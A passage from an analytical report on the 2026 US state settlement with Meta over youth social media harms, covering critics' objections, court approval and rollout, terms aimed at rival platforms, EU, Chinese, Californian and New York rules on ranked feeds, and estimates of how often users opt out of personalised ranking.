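By the table's rough estimate, removing ranking for American teenagers would cost shareholders about $9 billion, almost the same as the guaranteed payments. On those assumptions, Meta would have been about as willing to agree to a newest-first feed for every teenager as to pay the states. The estimate leaves out what teenagers will be worth to advertisers as adults, so the true cost was probably higher. Still, it suggests the states might have won more concessions on ranking if they had asked for less cash.

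### Objections to the deal, and the states' case for it

The Center for Digital Democracy, which campaigns against commercial surveillance, welcomed the new protections but objected that they change individual features and not the advertising business, "the engine that drives them". Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so it will still have a reason to hold that attention by other means. The Center wants rules on what such systems may do to young people and an end to advertising aimed at them.

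In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC calls the non-algorithmic feed the settlement's strongest tool for reducing compulsive use, but objects that teenagers have to choose it. It also objects that Meta may keep using records of their behaviour to work out what keeps them on the app. EPIC would let platforms shape a feed only from preferences that users have deliberately expressed, unless an adult asks for more. This would keep some personalisation while removing much of what makes a feed hard to stop using, and it might cost Meta less than a newest-first feed.

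Florida refused to sign the settlement, and its attorney-general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm. Even if Meta pays the conditional part, they come to about $60 per resident of the states that signed, while New Mexico's awards come to $440 per resident. This comparison overstates New Mexico's advantage, because Meta may reduce those awards on appeal, whereas most of the settlement is guaranteed. Florida is still in court, and the outcome of its case will help show whether the other states settled for too little.

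Arturo Béjar, who had testified at the trial, told Ortutay and colleagues that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He compared a time limit to rationing cigarettes, which are just as bad for a person during the permitted hours. He objects to what the ranking shows, which the time limit does not change.

Other critics think the deal goes too far. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that all users, including adults, must now have their age estimated, and that parents get a lot of information about teenagers' online lives. Massachusetts answers that nobody will have to submit a government ID. Meta must also limit how it uses the data from these checks, a safeguard that EPIC welcomed.

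Lawfare calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressure a company to restrict speech that the First Amendment would stop them from restricting by law. Keller also worries about free expression, and adds that the public and the teenagers concerned had no chance to challenge the terms. The free-speech objection is most serious for the rules on age-appropriate content, because a time limit treats all posts alike, though it also restricts how much teenagers can read and say.

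The states' main argument for settling is speed. Bonta said the changes would come "within months", whereas Meta could have appealed against a verdict for years. In their *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the states and Meta say they negotiated for more than two years with help from technical experts. Massachusetts calls the settlement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says the deal is "not perfect" but includes many protections her group had long sought.

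The case that legal pressure forced Meta to change is strong for the time limits and hidden like counts, which Meta had refused or offered only as options. It is weak for ranking, because the states obtained little more than Meta already has to offer adults in Europe.

### Approval, rollout and the rivals

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day the parties announced it, after pressing the lawyers on its details at a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The Daily Journal reported that she largely supported it but worried that teenagers might get around the parental controls. The judgment took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land (2026).

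The deadline is therefore late February 2027. Massachusetts expects the protections for teenagers to take effect four to six months after the settlement, and the full age-check system within a year. The earliest date is around the end of December 2026, so it is too early to measure how the changes affect teenagers or Meta's revenue.

The new limits will not help teenagers whom the age-checking software misses. Meta's own staff once estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of teenagers had registered as adults. The Center for Digital Democracy points out that Meta builds this software and has a commercial interest in its results.

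The conditional terms partly solve the problem that a platform loses users to its rivals if it restrains itself alone. If the other platforms sign up, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour, its night-time block runs from 10 pm to 7 am, and both last ten years instead of five. Meta describes the stricter limit as one hour per app, while the present one covers Facebook and Instagram together. A teenager who splits her time equally between the two could then still spend two hours a day on them, but one who uses only Instagram would lose an hour.

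The states also receive more money if Meta's rivals agree to limits. Keller found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor quoted in Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*, says the arrangement "fuses the interests" of Meta and the attorneys-general. Meta would owe another $5.3 billion, but the limits on YouTube and TikTok would stop them from taking its teenage users.

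YouTube and TikTok have little reason to volunteer, because they would pay billions of dollars, lose some of their young audience and receive none of Meta's extra payment. They might agree if they feared a worse result in court, since California and New York are leading a lawsuit against TikTok and thousands of private suits name several platforms.

Neither TikTok nor YouTube's owner, Google, answered reporters' questions in August. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama alone. It will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys-general settle with it. Keller reports that some of the settlement's wording is identical to Meta's but finds its product changes weaker. Even the full $300 million to Alabama would be far too small to release Meta's conditional $5.3 billion payment.

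### Laws that let users turn ranking off

A settlement binds one company, and only in the states that signed it. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. For each of its recommender systems, a platform must offer at least one version that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

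The law does not require the alternative feed to take any particular form, such as showing the newest posts first. When European users turn off personalisation on TikTok, the For You feed shows videos that are popular in their area and around the world. Popularity is a measure of engagement, so a feed without profiling can still favour posts that provoke people. Turning off personalisation also removes most of TikTok's appeal, whereas Facebook users still see their friends' posts.

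In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had made it too hard for users to stay out of the ranked feed. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had sued because Facebook and Instagram went back to that feed when users closed the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to save users' choices and make the option easy to find, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

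Meta earns €5 million in about a quarter of an hour, so the penalty alone could hardly have persuaded it to make an expensive change. But saving a setting that few people use also costs almost nothing. The American settlement lets teenagers make the plain feed their default, so their choice should persist too.

The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. It may fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue, about $12 billion for Meta on its 2025 figures. If the company ignores a decision, the Commission can add up to 5 per cent of its average daily revenue for each day until the company complies, or about $10 billion over a year for Meta. If Europe brings in a quarter of Meta's revenue and removing ranking there would cost a tenth of that, obeying would cost $5 billion a year, half as much as the maximum daily penalties.

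The Commission has begun to use these powers against addictive design. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act with endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. It suggested that TikTok might have to introduce effective breaks and change the recommender system. TikTok rejected the finding. If the Commission upholds it, the case would go further than Article 38, because it concerns the default feed.

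China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations easily and to stop providing them immediately when a user does so. Users can also delete the labels a company has attached to them. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction, but that is much harder to check than whether an app has an off switch.

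### Laws that change the default for children

California and New York passed stronger laws for minors in 2024. Both forbid platforms to give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees. This is roughly a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device. Children can still search and see posts from accounts they follow.

| Rule | Who it covers | Personalised ranking at the start | Who can change it |
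|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | All users of very large platforms | On | The user |
| China, 2022 rules | All users | On | The user |
| Meta's settlement | Under-18s in participating states | On | The teenager or a parent |
| California's law | Under-18s | Off | A parent |
| New York's law | Under-18s | Off | A parent |

If a parent does nothing, her child gets the ranked feed under the settlement but not under the Californian and New York laws.

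A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025 but blocked its rule on like counts. Meta has since brought its own challenge, arguing that the law's limits on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment. Until January 2027, platforms need only apply California's law to users they know are minors; after that, they must start working out users' ages. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney-general issues final rules.

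Age checks are a difficulty here too. New York's standards require platforms to be 98 per cent accurate in detecting attempts to get round the checks, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Utah's law would require overall accuracy of 95 per cent, but a court has blocked it while an industry group challenges it.

### How many people use an opt-out

Platforms have published little about how many people use the options that these laws require. The best evidence, from Meta's setting for like counts, suggests that very few do. About 3.5 per cent of young Instagram users hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35 per cent of people kept them hidden when that was the default.

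Applying these rates to ranking gives a rough idea of how much the default is worth. The table is again based on the assumptions that American teenagers bring in 3 per cent of Meta's revenue, or $6 billion a year, and would spend 10 per cent less time if given a plain feed. The 80 per cent in the last row is invented.

| Ranking for American teenagers | Share with a plain feed | Revenue lost each year |
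|---|---|---|
| On, with an opt-out | 3.5% | $21 million |
| Off, but the teenager can turn it on | 35% | $210 million |
| Off, and only a parent can turn it on | 80% | $480 million |

Changing the default multiplies the cost by ten, and requiring a parent's consent more than doubles it again. This would explain why a company might accept an opt-out in a settlement but fight a law like California's in court. Like counts are an imperfect guide, though, because many people hardly notice them, while a teenager whose favourite videos have vanished will look hard for the setting that brings them back.

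A default also does little if users can easily dismiss it. TikTok gave teenagers a one-hour limit that they could extend by entering a passcode. In TikTok's tests, average use fell only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit. Meta's new limit should be harder to dismiss because only a parent can lift it.

Parents may not often use their other new power. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that, at the end of 2022, fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on. Even if all of those parents had required a non-personalised feed, more than 90 per cent of teenagers would have kept the ranked feed unless they turned it off themselves.

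Prompts may work better than settings that users have to find themselves. When Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track people in 2021, most users refused, although few had previously gone into their settings to stop it. Refusing made no visible difference to their apps, whereas turning off ranking changes the whole feed, so a smaller share of users will probably turn it off when Meta prompts them. The result will depend heavily on the wording and how often teenagers see the prompt.
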